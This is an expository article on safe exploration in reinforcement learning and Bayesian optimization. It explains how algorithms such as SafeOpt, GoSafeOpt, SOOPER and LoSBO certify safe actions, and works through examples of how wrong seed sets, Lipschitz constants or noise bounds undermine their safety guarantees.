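# Safe exploration when the assumptions about the environment are wrong

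## What a safe exploration guarantee promises and why it needs assumptions

Safe exploration is the problem of trying new actions in order to learn, without violating a safety constraint while learning. It arises in reinforcement learning, where a program improves its behaviour by acting and observing the results, and in Bayesian optimization, which searches for the best setting of a machine or a treatment in as few trials as possible. Both need exploration because a learner that only repeats what already works never finds anything better. Common exploration rules sometimes pick an action at random, or treat every untried action as promising. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) pointed out that such rules do nothing to avoid dangerous actions. A bad trial only loses points in an Atari game, but it can do permanent damage to a robot or a patient.

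Many algorithms come with a proof of safety. Each proof depends on structural priors, which are assumptions about the environment that the designer fixes before any data arrive. If a structural prior is false, the proof no longer applies, but the algorithm may keep running exactly as before.

### A quadrotor with two gains

Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016), in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, tuned two numbers, called gains, in the position controller of a small commercial quadrotor. One gain sets how aggressively the drone chases a target position, and the other damps its speed. A bad pair makes the drone unstable, and some of the candidate pairs would certainly have crashed it. The researchers had no model of the manufacturer's on-board controller, so they had to find the best pair by flying. Their algorithm repeatedly chose a pair, flew the drone towards a point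 one metre away and scored five seconds of flight. Starting from a pair that flew poorly but stably, it reached a fast, smooth controller in 30 flights and never tried a pair below the safety limit.

In safe exploration, the state is the situation at a given moment, which for the drone means its position, velocity, tilt and rotation. An action is whatever the learner chooses. In most reinforcement learning, an action is a command issued in a particular state, and a policy is the rule that picks a command for each state. In tuning problems, the learner chooses a complete setting of the controller, so each pair of gains is one action. The safety function f measures how safely each action x turns out. The safety threshold h is the lowest acceptable value, so x is safe when f(x) ≥ h. The learner does not know f and gets only noisy measurements of it at the actions it tries.

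In these flights the safety function was the performance score. A safety function can also measure a separate quantity, such as the drone's smallest distance from an obstacle during a flight. Berkenkamp and colleagues allowed for several safety functions because a controller with aggressive gains can track a target well on average and still overshoot.

Medical devices pose the same problem. In *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) considered electrodes implanted over the spinal cord to help patients recover from injury. The algorithm must find useful stimulation patterns without applying painful ones. A follow-up, *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, used a related algorithm in a clinical setting, where it explored a larger safe region than expert physicians did and found a better stimulation strategy. In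 *Failure modes and mitigations for Bayesian optimization of neuromodulation parameters*, Dastin-van Rijn and Widge (2025) note that slightly too much current in the wrong place is enough to start a seizure, and that sensitivity varies from patient to patient. A fixed range of permitted settings therefore suits individual patients poorly.

When actions change the state, an action can also make harm unavoidable before any harm occurs. Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter (2021), in *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies*, give the example of a tightrope walker who has lost balance but not yet fallen, and can no longer do anything to prevent the fall. Definitions of safety for such problems therefore take into account what can happen after the current state. Bıyık, Margoliash and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, count a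 state as safe only if the learner can get back from it to a state already known to be safe.

### The conditional form of a guarantee

Nearly all the theorems in this field share one form:

If assumptions A₁, …, Aₖ hold, then P( f(xₜ) ≥ h at every step t ) ≥ 1 − δ.

Here xₜ is the action at step t and δ is a small number that the user picks, such as 0.01. The standard example is SafeOpt, an algorithm by Sui and colleagues. Its safety theorem assumes that f changes no faster than a known rate, that f is not too complex in a precise sense, that measurement errors average out to zero and stay below a known size, and that the user supplies at least one safe action. Recent theorems have the same form but differ in the details. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) lists five assumptions and guarantees safety with probability at least 1 −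 Tδ over T iterations.

*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) is explicit that δ is a probability over the process that generates the data, while f itself is fixed. δ is therefore not the overall chance that something goes wrong. It covers the chance that random disturbances make a bad pair of gains look good several flights in a row, but not the chance that f changes faster than the engineer assumed. Berkenkamp and colleagues remark that their theorem holds even if an adversary chooses the function from the assumed class. The theorem gives no bound for a function outside that class.

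Suppose an engineer sets δ = 0.01 and thinks there is a 10% chance that one of the assumptions is false. The engineer can conclude only that the probability of a violation is at most 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01, or about 11%. Lowering δ to 0.0001 reduces this bound only to about 10%, because almost all of it comes from the chance that an assumption is false, which the theorem does not include.

It also matters whether the probability applies to the whole run or to a single step. Roderick and colleagues warn that a learner that is safe only with high probability at each step is certain to take a dangerous action if it runs long enough. With an independent 1% risk per step, the chance of at least one violation is 63% after 100 steps. The factor T in a bound such as 1 − Tδ accounts for this, so 95% confidence over 1,000 iterations requires a δ of at most 0.00005.

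### Hard safety and average safety

Hard safety means that the learner takes no unsafe action at any step, with certainty or with probability at least 1 − δ. Much of the literature on "safe reinforcement learning" aims for something weaker. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) distinguishes seven common constraints. One of the most popular limits the expected total safety cost over an episode. The strictest constraints must hold at every time step with probability one.

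*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) gives a small example of how limiting damage in every episode differs from limiting it on average. At each turn, an agent can go left, which earns one unit of reward and causes one unit of damage, or go right and stop. If total damage must never exceed 5, the best policy goes left five times and then stops, so damage is exactly 5 in every episode. If only expected damage must stay within 5, the best policy goes left with probability 5/6 at each turn. Damage still averages 5, but about a third of episodes exceed 5, and roughly one in forty reaches 20 or more.

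The chance constraint lies between these and limits the probability that an episode ever enters an unsafe state. That probability can never exceed the expected number of unsafe visits, so a tight enough limit on the expected number also limits the probability. Limiting the probability does not limit the expected number in the same way, because a single rare episode may contain hundreds of violations. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, stress that the two formulations are not equivalent, and that many well-known methods do not keep even the average constraint satisfied during training. With their method for chance constraints, if the first policy is safe, then with high probability every later policy in training respects the limit up to a margin that reflects estimation error. They used it to train controllers for a humanoid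 robot and a small drone, and they acknowledge that some of the assumptions behind the guarantee did not hold in those experiments.

*Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023) lets the user choose a target violation rate α, and SafeOpt corresponds to α = 0.

Average harm is a reasonable target when later good behaviour can make up for earlier harm, as with a film recommendation that a viewer dislikes, but a poor one when the harm is irreparable. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, therefore require the total probability of catastrophe to approach zero, whereas standard theory requires this only of the average loss per step. If the risk at each step is one divided by the square root of the total number of steps in the run, the average risk approaches zero as the run gets longer. But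 in a run of 10,000 steps, the risk is still 1% per step, and the chance of getting through the whole run without a catastrophe is negligible.

### Why no learner can do without assumptions

Researchers have long recognized that safe exploration requires some prior knowledge. *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2014) noted that a learner exploring at random must visit an undesirable state before it can label the state undesirable. Sui and colleagues called the problem without assumptions "clearly a hopeless task".

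Suppose two environments, E₁ and E₂, have the same states, actions and measurement noise, and differ only in the consequences of one action, a. This action is harmless in E₁, where it may even be the best action available, but fatal in E₂. A learner is any rule, possibly randomised, that chooses the next action from the record of past actions and observations. The record is empty at the first step, so the learner picks a with the same probability in both environments. If it picks another action, its observations have the same distribution in both, so the probability of picking a at the second step is also the same. The same argument applies at every later step until the learner tries a, so before then it has no evidence that could distinguish E₁ from E₂.

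Let p be the probability that the learner ever tries a in E₁. Then p is also the probability that it tries a in E₂, where doing so is a violation. Safety with probability at least 1 − δ in E₂ requires p ≤ δ, so a learner that is safe in both environments almost never tries a, even in E₁, where a is harmless.

The same reasoning covers many actions at once. Let E₂ be an environment in which every action outside some starting set is fatal. A learner with δ = 0.01 that must be safe in E₂ will never leave the starting set in at least 99 runs out of 100, whatever the true environment is like. Without a starting set, the learner may fail at its first step, as Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause point out in *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning*. A better algorithm does not avoid these limits, because the argument holds for any level of intelligence or computing power.

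Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, prove a quantitative version. In their model, an agent sees an input and either abstains, for a reward of zero, or commits to a policy prepared in advance, for a reward that is at most 1 and can be arbitrarily negative. The reward for committing is positive at a familiar reference input and changes by at most L per unit of distance between inputs. If all T inputs of a run lie at distance T from the reference, the reward for committing might be 1 everywhere, or it might fall steadily to 1 − LT at that distance. Both possibilities satisfy the assumptions, and abstaining gives no information about which is true. If the two are equally likely, an agent that ever commits loses at least (LT − 1)/2 in expectation compared with the best choice, and one that never commits loses at least T/2. In both cases the loss grows in proportion to the length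 of the run.

This result extends the basic argument to an agent that already has a structural prior (smoothness) and a safe fallback (abstaining). These are too weak to provide information about inputs so far away. An assumption helps only if it rules out the environment in which the actions in question are fatal, or lets the agent learn about those actions without trying them. Smoothness lets the agent learn about nearby settings this way, because a good result at one setting is evidence about its neighbours. A mentor, a trusted person or policy the agent can ask, provides the information directly.

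A learner may need only a little knowledge to explore safely, but it must have that knowledge before it starts. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* notes that very little prior knowledge of tigers is enough to tell which of two ways of learning about them is safer.

### The usual structural priors

| Structural prior | What the designer assumes | Its job in the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Safe seed set | Certain actions, states or policies are safe from the start | Gives the learner a first move |
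| Smoothness | The safety function changes by at most L, the Lipschitz constant, per unit of distance between actions | Extends evidence from tried actions to untried neighbours |
| Model class | The safety function, or the system's behaviour, belongs to a family of limited complexity | Fixes how much uncertainty remains after a given amount of data |
| Known dynamics | The effect of each action on the state follows a known model, exactly or within a stated error | Shows where an action leads and whether the learner can return |
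| Noise bound | Measurement errors rarely or never exceed a known size | Limits how far a measurement can mislead |

Few methods use all five. Bıyık and colleagues study environments without randomness, so they need no noise bound. They guarantee safety with certainty, given a seed set and smooth dynamics. Roderick and colleagues replace smoothness with analogies. The designer states in advance which situations behave alike and how closely, so practice on a low rope counts as evidence about a high one. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from an approximate model, which may come from a simulator or old data. It also assumes a limit on the model's error and one policy that is safe under every model within that limit.

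These variations mostly replace one assumption with another. For example, some SafeOpt-like algorithms drop the limit on complexity but need a known L and noise bound to guarantee safety. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) argues that L and the noise bound are also unknown in practice, and that L is about as hard to estimate as the complexity limit it replaces.

### Gaussian processes and confidence bounds

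Much of this work, including SafeOpt, represents the unknown safety function with a Gaussian process, a probability model over functions that gives every possible input a predicted value and an uncertainty. The model's kernel determines how strongly the values at two inputs are related. A flight with one pair of gains is informative about distant pairs if the kernel falls off slowly with distance, but only about close neighbours if it falls off quickly. For the quadrotor, Berkenkamp and colleagues chose a kernel under which changing a gain by 0.05 to 0.1 could greatly alter performance.

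After each measurement the algorithm updates the model to give the posterior, a new prediction μ(x) and uncertainty σ(x) for every input x. The uncertainty is small near inputs that the learner has tried and large elsewhere. A confidence bound turns these into a range, from μ(x) − βσ(x) to μ(x) + βσ(x), which should contain the true value f(x). In the simplest scheme the learner may try x only if the lower end of the range is at or above the threshold h. Suppose h = 0 and some untried pair has μ = 3 and σ = 1. With β = 2 the lower end is 1, so the learner may fly that pair, but with β = 4 the lower end is −1 and it may not.

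Fiedler and colleagues explain that the uncertainty σ(x) alone cannot justify a choice of β, because it describes one input at a time under the model's own assumptions, while safety needs a range that contains the real function at every input and every step at once. The theorems obtain such a range by computing β from δ, the noise bound, and the RKHS norm of f, which measures how complex f is relative to the kernel. Nobody observes that norm, so the user has to assume an upper limit for it.

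For the quadrotor flights, Berkenkamp and colleagues set β to 2 instead of computing it this way. They say this roughly limits the failure probability of each iteration, not of the whole run. Their 30 flights without a violation are good evidence that the chosen kernel and multiplier suited that drone, but not a test of the theorem. They did, however, fix the kernel's settings before the first flight and leave them unchanged, because refitting a kernel to data that the algorithm selects can produce ranges that miss the true function.

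### Too optimistic and too pessimistic

A structural prior that is too optimistic can let the learner try unsafe settings, while one that is too cautious can stop it from exploring. Suppose, with invented numbers and no measurement noise, that a nerve stimulator starts at a setting with a comfort score of 10. The score must stay at or above 4, and it can fall by as much as 2 per milliamp. If the designer assumes this rate, the learner can certify settings up to 3 milliamps away as safe. If the designer assumes a fall of at most 1 per milliamp, the learner accepts settings up to 6 milliamps away, where the true score could be −2. If the designer assumes 20 per milliamp, the learner accepts only settings within 0.3 milliamps, so on a device that moves in steps of 0.5 milliamps it will never try a new one.

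Berkenkamp and colleagues say that a wrong value for the Lipschitz constant L leads to either excessive caution or unsafe trials, and *PACSBO* (2024) makes the same point about the upper bound on the RKHS norm. Only setting these values too low is misspecification in the strict sense, meaning that the true environment lies outside what the prior allows. An overestimated L is still a valid upper bound, so the safety theorem still holds, as Bıyık and colleagues note, but exploration is slower.

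Fiedler and colleagues found that the theoretically valid confidence bounds available to earlier users of SafeOpt could be too wide to allow any exploration. To their knowledge, every earlier implementation had used some rule of thumb instead, and so had lost the safety guarantee. When assumptions are too cautious, the algorithm stops proposing new settings, which gives the engineer a reason to loosen one. But assumptions that are too optimistic can go unnoticed until the unsafe trial, because the measurements taken before it may be consistent with them.

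## Safe seed sets and how a certified region grows from them

A learner starts from its safe seed set and extends its certified region, the set of actions it treats as safe, by measuring and extrapolating. Seeds usually come from current practice, a simulator or careful manual tests. *GoSafeOpt* (Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues, 2023) notes that for a mobile robot, a controller that barely moves the robot may be enough.

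### How SafeOpt works

Sui and colleagues start SafeOpt with a finite list of actions, a seed set, the safety threshold h, the Lipschitz constant L and a Gaussian process model. In the original algorithm the function f is both the score to maximise and the safety function. For every action x, SafeOpt stores an interval that should contain f(x), with lower end ℓ(x) and upper end u(x). It then runs a loop:

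1. Each seed action starts with the interval "h or more". Every other action starts with no limits.
2. The Gaussian process supplies a confidence range for each action, and SafeOpt keeps the overlap between that range and the stored interval. Lower ends therefore never fall, and upper ends never rise.
3. SafeOpt certifies a new action x′ if some certified action x satisfies ℓ(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h, where d is the distance between the two actions. Even if f fell as fast as L allows on the way from x to x′, it would still be at least h on arrival.
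4. SafeOpt picks out two kinds of certified action. A potential maximiser has an upper end at least as high as the best lower end found so far. An expander is an action that would certify at least one new neighbour if its true value were as high as its upper end.
5. SafeOpt tries whichever of these actions has the widest interval, records the noisy result and returns to step 2.

Step 4 includes expanders because the actions at the edge of the region often score poorly. Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with a simpler rule that always tries the certified action whose confidence interval has the highest upper end. They drew 100 random functions from the same Gaussian process that the algorithms assumed, and ran both rules from 100 safe seeds on each function. The simpler rule sometimes didn't try low-scoring actions just above the threshold, so it couldn't expand the region past them and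 stayed at a local optimum. On average, SafeOpt came closer to the best safely reachable score.

### An example without noise

Suppose that h = 0 and that f(x) = 1 for every setting up to x = 3. Beyond 3, f falls by 2 per unit, so it reaches zero at x = 3.5 and is negative after that. The designer supplies the seed x = 2 and the correct constant L = 2. Without noise, one trial reveals f(x) exactly, and a setting with value f(x) certifies everything within f(x)/2 of it. To the right of the seed, the region grows like this:

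| Setting tried | Measured value | Certified region now reaches |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 2.5 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 3.5 |
| 3.5 | 0 | 3.5 |

The learner reaches the last safe setting and stops there without trying an unsafe one. It gets that far because f falls at exactly the assumed rate.

Measurement noise makes the certified region smaller. Suppose repeated trials can establish each value only to within 0.2. The learner must then subtract 0.2 from every measured value before extrapolating, and the region stops at 3.4. If the measurements were accurate only to within 1, the learner could not certify anything beyond its seed.

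### The safety proof as an induction

Sui and colleagues leave the detailed proof to a longer version of their paper. Sukhija and colleagues write out an induction for their own algorithm, which includes SafeOpt's expansion rule. Their induction covers runs in which the Gaussian process's range contains the true value for every action at every step. If the assumptions about noise and complexity hold, this happens with probability at least 1 − δ. In such a run, after every update, each stored interval still contains the true value and each certified action is still safe.

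In the base case, only the seed actions are certified. They are safe by assumption, so the lower end of h stored for them is correct. The intervals for the other actions have no limits yet, so they cannot be wrong.

For the inductive step, suppose both statements hold before an update. The new lower end for x is either the old one or the one from the Gaussian process, and neither exceeds f(x). The same reasoning applies to the upper end. If SafeOpt now certifies x′ because of its neighbour x, then

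f(x′) ≥ f(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ ℓ(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h.

The first inequality holds because L is a valid limit on how fast f changes, and the second holds because the lower end is correct. The third is the expansion rule. SafeOpt tries only certified actions, so every trial is safe.

The proof uses the safety of the seeds only in the base case, and the algorithm never checks that they are safe. In the text of their paper, Sui and colleagues ask for a seed set with at least one safe action, but their theorem requires every seed to be safe. The difference matters if an engineer lists ten settings believing that most of them are safe, because SafeOpt treats all ten as certified.

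### When the seed is unsafe

In the example, suppose the designer chooses x = 3.6 as the only seed, where the true value is −0.2. The learner has no other certified setting, so its first trial is at 3.6 and causes harm. Neither a smaller δ nor a larger L would prevent this, because SafeOpt doesn't test a seed before trying it.

Without noise, the measurement of −0.2 doesn't overlap with the stored interval "0 or more", so the interval for this setting immediately becomes empty. If all the assumptions were true, an empty interval would appear with probability at most δ, so it is strong evidence that one of them is false. SafeOpt's published pseudocode has no step for this case, but an engineer could easily add one that halts the run.

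The contradiction takes longer to appear when measurements are noisy. Suppose each measurement has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the confidence range extends two standard deviations either way. After n trials of the same setting, the range is roughly the average result plus or minus 1/√n. Its upper end falls below zero only after about 25 trials, all of them harmful.

Even then, SafeOpt does not withdraw the seed's certificate. Membership depends on the lower end, which starts at h and can never fall. Sukhija and colleagues store the two ends separately, so in this example their lower end would stay at 0 while the upper end dropped to −0.2. Their version also allows the score and the safety function to be different quantities, so an unsafe seed can remain a potential maximiser, and the algorithm may keep trying it to learn more about its score. Baumann, Marco and colleagues corrected the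 update rule in *GoSafe* (2021) after publication so that it always keeps every action certified earlier. This permanence does no harm when the assumptions are true, and it helps the algorithm make steady progress, but it also means that a wrong seed stays certified.

The mistake does not spread to other settings as long as L and the confidence ranges are correct. To certify a different setting, SafeOpt needs a neighbour whose confidence range has a lower end strictly above h. The seed assumption supplies a lower end of exactly h, which certifies only the seed itself. A lower end above h must come from measurements, so it is correct whether or not the seed is safe. If the designer had listed both 2 and 3.6 as seeds, the region around 2 would still have grown to 3.5 and stopped there, leaving the unsafe setting at 3.6 as an isolated point.

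This protection depends on the modest starting value. Suppose the designer also specifies that the score at 3.6 is at least 1. SafeOpt would then certify everything from 3.1 to 4.1 before taking any measurement, even though the true score at 4.1 is −1.2.

### Seeds that are safe but too small

A safe seed can still leave the learner far from the best action. Suppose f in the example becomes positive again at x = 5 and rises to 4 at x = 7. From the seed at 2, SafeOpt still stops at 3.5, and the best score it finds is 1. It cannot cross the unsafe gap in small steps, and it cannot certify any point beyond the gap from measurements on the near side.

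Sui and colleagues therefore measure success against the best action in the safely reachable set. They define this set by applying the expansion rule to the seed repeatedly, with every value known to within an error ε, until no new action qualifies. They prove that SafeOpt eventually finds an action within ε of the best one in this set. In their tests on random functions, an algorithm with no safety constraint found higher scores than the best safely reachable one, and this difference is part of the performance lost by requiring safety.

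A seed is also more useful when its value is well above the threshold, because it certifies settings farther away. In the example, a seed at x = 3.45 is safe, but its value is only 0.1, so it certifies settings no more than 0.05 away. If the device moves in steps of 0.1, the learner never leaves the seed, although every setting from there down to 2 is safe.

*Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2020) proposes an algorithm that begins by sampling at random from the seed set. Once the seed set was large enough, the algorithm outperformed two SafeOpt-like methods, whose reachable sets did not include the global optimum. This approach requires the designer to declare more actions safe in advance.

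### Searching for separate safe regions

SafeOpt assumes that harm follows immediately from choosing an action. With a robot there is often time to intervene, because a bad controller may take a second or more to bring the machine near a dangerous state. Baumann and colleagues use this time to look for safe controllers that SafeOpt could never reach. Their algorithm, GoSafe, works in three stages:

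1. It runs SafeOpt on the controller settings, always starting the robot from the same state.
2. It also varies the starting state, to learn from which states each known controller is safe.
3. It tries controllers outside the certified region while monitoring the robot. If the robot reaches the border of the states from which a known controller can keep it safe, GoSafe switches to that controller as a backup.

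A trial that finishes without a switch reveals a new safe controller, and SafeOpt can then explore around it.

Baumann and colleagues tested GoSafe on a Furuta pendulum, a pole hinged to a rotating arm that must keep it upright. Most trials in the third stage ended early with a switch to the backup, but the algorithm eventually found a second safe region with a slightly better controller. The pole never fell. For comparison, they ran a method that discourages unsafe trials without forbidding them, which found similar controllers in 28 and 18 trials, with 10 and 7 failures. They gave that method a smoother model to speed up its search, so the two methods' speeds are not directly comparable.

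GoSafe has to explore the possible states actively, which becomes impractical beyond about three state dimensions. GoSafeOpt avoids this by storing the states that the robot passes through during safe trials. If a controller is safe for a whole trial, it is also safe from every state along the way, so each stored state comes with a backup controller. During a risky trial, the robot may continue only while some stored controller a and state s satisfy

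ℓ(a) ≥ Lₛ · (distance from the current state to s + m).

Here ℓ(a) is the lower bound on the controller's safety margin, Lₛ limits how fast safety changes with the state, and m is the farthest the robot can move between two measurements. If ℓ(a) = 1, Lₛ = 2 and m = 0.1, the robot may continue while it is within 0.4 of the stored state.

Sukhija and colleagues tried GoSafeOpt on a robot arm with seven joints. In one simulated task, SafeOpt could hardly improve on its seed, while GoSafeOpt moved to a separate safe region and came within 0.007 of the best score found by an exhaustive search. About 99.9% of GoSafeOpt's trials were safe, compared with 100% for SafeOpt. The failures happened during the local, SafeOpt-like stage, and the researchers expect SafeOpt would have failed the same way if it had started in that region. On the real arm, GoSafeOpt completed three runs of 50 trials without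 a violation and found a better controller than a version of SafeOpt did.

These methods search more widely than SafeOpt but need more assumptions. The designer must know limits on how fast safety changes with the state and on how far the system moves between measurements. The current state must also determine what happens next, regardless of how the system got there. Safety has to be a condition on each moment, such as distance from a wall. If it were a limit on accumulated damage, the damage before the switch and the damage after it could each be acceptable while the total was too high. Sukhija and colleagues acknowledge that such assumptions are hard to verify in practice. They used a simulator to find plausible ranges for several settings and then refined them with controlled trials on the arm.

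A backup also has to act in time. It can catch a pendulum before the pole falls, but it helps little if the harm is immediate, as with a painful pulse from a nerve stimulator. If the only seed controller is unsafe, its stored margin is zero, so the test fails at the start of every risky trial and GoSafeOpt switches to that unsafe controller.

### Policies as seeds

In controller tuning, each seed is a complete policy. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) started from such seeds and used a modified SafeOpt that drops the Lipschitz constant and certifies new controllers from the confidence ranges alone. This approach suits policies with a few parameters, but a neural network has far too many to search this way.

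Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, use one cautious policy as the seed for learning with a neural network. This policy, called the policy prior, can come from a simulator or from old data. Their algorithm, SOOPER, also learns a model of the dynamics. The safety constraint limits the expected total cost of an episode, with later costs counting for less, so a single episode can still exceed the limit.

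Before each step, the learned policy proposes an action. SOOPER adds the cost so far to a pessimistic forecast of the cost of taking that action and following the policy prior from then on. If the total is below the budget, SOOPER takes the action. Otherwise, it follows the policy prior for the rest of the episode. For example, if the budget is 10 and the episode has cost 4 so far, SOOPER accepts an action with a forecast of 5 and rejects one with a forecast of 7, ignoring the discount on later costs.

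The safety proof is again by induction. At the start, the policy prior can complete the episode within the budget. Each accepted action leaves enough of the budget for the prior to finish, so the agent can still switch to it without exceeding the budget.

The theorem assumes that:

- random disturbances follow a Gaussian distribution
- the dynamics, reward and cost change no faster than known limits
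- the dynamics have limited complexity relative to a known kernel
- the policy prior meets the budget under every model considered plausible at the start
- the prior costs no more than the best safe policy from any state
- the learned model's uncertainty ranges contain the true dynamics

Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks whose dynamics differed from those used to train the prior. In all five, it stayed within the budget on average throughout training. They also used it to train a small remote-controlled race car to reach a goal behind three tyres, starting from a prior policy made in a simulator. Across five runs, the car ended with about twice the prior's reward while staying within the budget. In another test, they added a random disturbance of up to 0.25 to each action, on a scale from −1 to 1, although the priors came from simulations without disturbances. SOOPER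 still met the constraint, which they attribute to sufficiently conservative priors.

All these tests started from priors designed to be safe. They are good evidence that the method tolerates inaccurate simulators and unfamiliar noise, but they do not show how it behaves with an unsafe prior. Part of the answer follows from the algorithm. Suppose the prior's true expected cost is 12 and the budget is 10. If the true dynamics are among the plausible models, the pessimistic forecast for the prior is at least 12, so an engineer who checks that forecast can find the problem before the first trial. SOOPER has no other fallback, so if it rejects the first proposed action, it runs the prior and exceeds the budget in expectation.

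The error is harder to notice if the designer has underestimated the gap between the simulator and reality. The plausible models may then exclude the true dynamics and give a forecast of 8 for the same prior. The initial check passes, and SOOPER accepts risky actions because it assumes it can still switch to the prior safely. When it does switch, the prior incurs more cost than forecast.

A prior policy can also be safe but use more of the safety budget than necessary. Wendl and colleagues explain that SOOPER may then miss the best safe policy and find only the best one it can reach while leaving enough budget to fall back on the prior. SafeOpt is similarly limited when its seed set is too small.

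### Why sequential problems need a way back

SafeOpt's trials are independent, so trying a poor but safe setting does not affect which settings are available next. When actions change the state, a learner can become trapped before any harm occurs. For example, a rover that certified locations only by their slope might drive onto the flat floor of a crater and have no safe way out because the walls are too steep to climb.

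Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, require that the learner can, with high probability, recover from any state it visits. Sui and colleagues describe this problem as more general than their own, but note that a safe policy may not exist, the algorithms are far more complex, and learning is not guaranteed to converge.

*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) adds a return requirement to SafeOpt's way of certifying states. The learner adds a state to the certified region only if the state passes the safety test, the learner can reach it from the existing region, and the learner can get back through states that also pass the test. To check these routes, the learner must know where each action leads, so the method needs known dynamics as an additional structural prior.

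The requirement to return also means that an error in the seed affects the whole certified region. In SafeOpt, an unsafe seed remains an isolated error because measurements support every other certificate. When return is required, the certificate of each new state includes a route back to older states, and ultimately to the seed. Suppose the seed is a charging station that the designer believes to be in sunlight, but it is in permanent shadow. Even if every slope on the rover's map is correct, every certified route leads back to a place where the battery will run down.

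Many experiments avoid the problem of getting back to the safe seed because a person or a machine resets the system after each trial. SOOPER's theory and tests assume such resets, and Wendl and colleagues name learning from a single uninterrupted run as an open problem. A method that depends on resets loses its guaranteed way back to the seed when nothing is there to reset the system.

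## Lipschitz constants that are too low or too high

SafeOpt extends its certified region with the Lipschitz constant L. The constant is valid if f satisfies the Lipschitz condition, which requires for every pair of inputs x and x′ that

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L·d(x, x′).

L thus bounds the slope of f, and engineers like it because it has a physical meaning. For example, a clinician can at least argue about whether a given loss of comfort per extra milliamp is plausible. Fiedler and colleagues relate L to sensitivity analysis, the established study of how strongly a system's outputs respond to its inputs.

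A learner that uses data from old actions to certify that new ones are safe needs some assumption of this kind. In *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, Yang, Zheng and Li (2026) consider a learner that acts only inside a zone where it can guarantee safety. They prove that the zone can grow only if the learner's model becomes more precise outside the zone, although all the data come from inside. Their algorithm gains this precision by deleting from its model every outcome that would require a slope greater than L.

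A single Lipschitz constant L must be at least as large as the steepest slope anywhere in the range and, when there are several inputs, in any direction. If a score can change by 10 per unit of one gain but only by 1 per unit of another, L must be about 10, and the learner's steps along the second gain are about ten times shorter than necessary. Rescaling the inputs fixes this if the engineer knows which one is more sensitive.

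### The earlier example with a wrong constant

In the noise-free example from the previous section, the threshold is 0, f(x) = 1 up to x = 3, and f falls by 2 per unit after that. Starting from x = 2 with the correct L = 2, the learner certified every setting up to 3.5, the last safe one, after three trials.

Suppose the designer assumes L = 0.5 instead. From the first measurement, 1 at x = 2, SafeOpt now certifies every setting up to x = 4 as safe. But f(4) = −1, and every setting beyond 3.5 is unsafe. SafeOpt tends to choose settings with wide confidence intervals, which are usually far from the data, so its second trial may well be at 4.

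The learner could have found the error without causing harm. Settings between 3 and 3.5 are still safe, but f already falls four times as fast there as the designer assumed. Measurements of 1 at x = 3 and 0.8 at x = 3.1 would have contradicted L = 0.5. However, a constant that is too low allows long steps, so the learner can skip the safe settings where it could have detected the error.

Suppose the designer assumes L = 20. Each measurement of 1 extends the region by only 0.05, so the learner needs 20 trials to certify the settings up to 3. After that the measured values shrink, and each trial covers a tenth of the remaining distance to 3.5. Getting within 0.01 of 3.5 takes 58 trials in all. All of them are safe, but 58 sessions with a patient may be far more than a clinic can offer.

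### Safety from the slope limit alone

Even with a correct L, SafeOpt can certify an unsafe setting if its Gaussian process gives confidence ranges that are too narrow. Fiedler and colleagues removed this dependence in an algorithm called Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimization (LoSBO). It requires a number E that no measurement error exceeds. After trying x and measuring y, LoSBO certifies x′ if

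y − E − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h.

The safety proof is short. The measurement y is the true value plus an error of at most E, so f(x) ≥ y − E. The slope limit then gives

f(x′) ≥ f(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ y − E − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h.

The seeds are safe by assumption, so by induction every certified setting is safe. This guarantee is deterministic, so LoSBO never tries an unsafe setting if the assumptions about the seeds, L and E hold.

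LoSBO still uses a Gaussian process to choose which certified setting to try next, but not to decide which settings to certify. A wrong kernel or a badly chosen multiplier β can therefore waste trials but cannot cause a violation. The user can also retune them during a run, whereas doing so in SafeOpt would invalidate its guarantee.

In exchange, LoSBO loses SafeOpt's proven guarantee of finding a nearly optimal setting among those it can safely reach. The proof holds only if the algorithm uses the same confidence ranges to certify settings as safe and to explore. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that LoSBO fails to explore properly in some pathological cases, though they found none in extensive experiments.

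LoSBO also depends heavily on E. SafeOpt can average out noise by repeating a trial, whereas LoSBO's rule uses each measurement separately. Suppose errors in the example never exceed 0.2, but a cautious engineer sets E = 1.2. No measurement at the seed can exceed 1.2, so the learner never certifies a neighbour, however often it repeats the trial. If E is too low, the guarantee fails. Gaussian noise, the usual model of measurement error, has no upper limit, so no finite E is strictly correct for it. With E at three standard deviations, there is about a 13% chance that at least one of 100 measurements is too high by more than E, although not every such error leads to an unsafe trial.

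In *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) suggest taking the Lipschitz constant L from physical knowledge or high-fidelity simulations, and say that practitioners must judge the assumptions case by case. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) mentions an application of the method to lateral control of cars.

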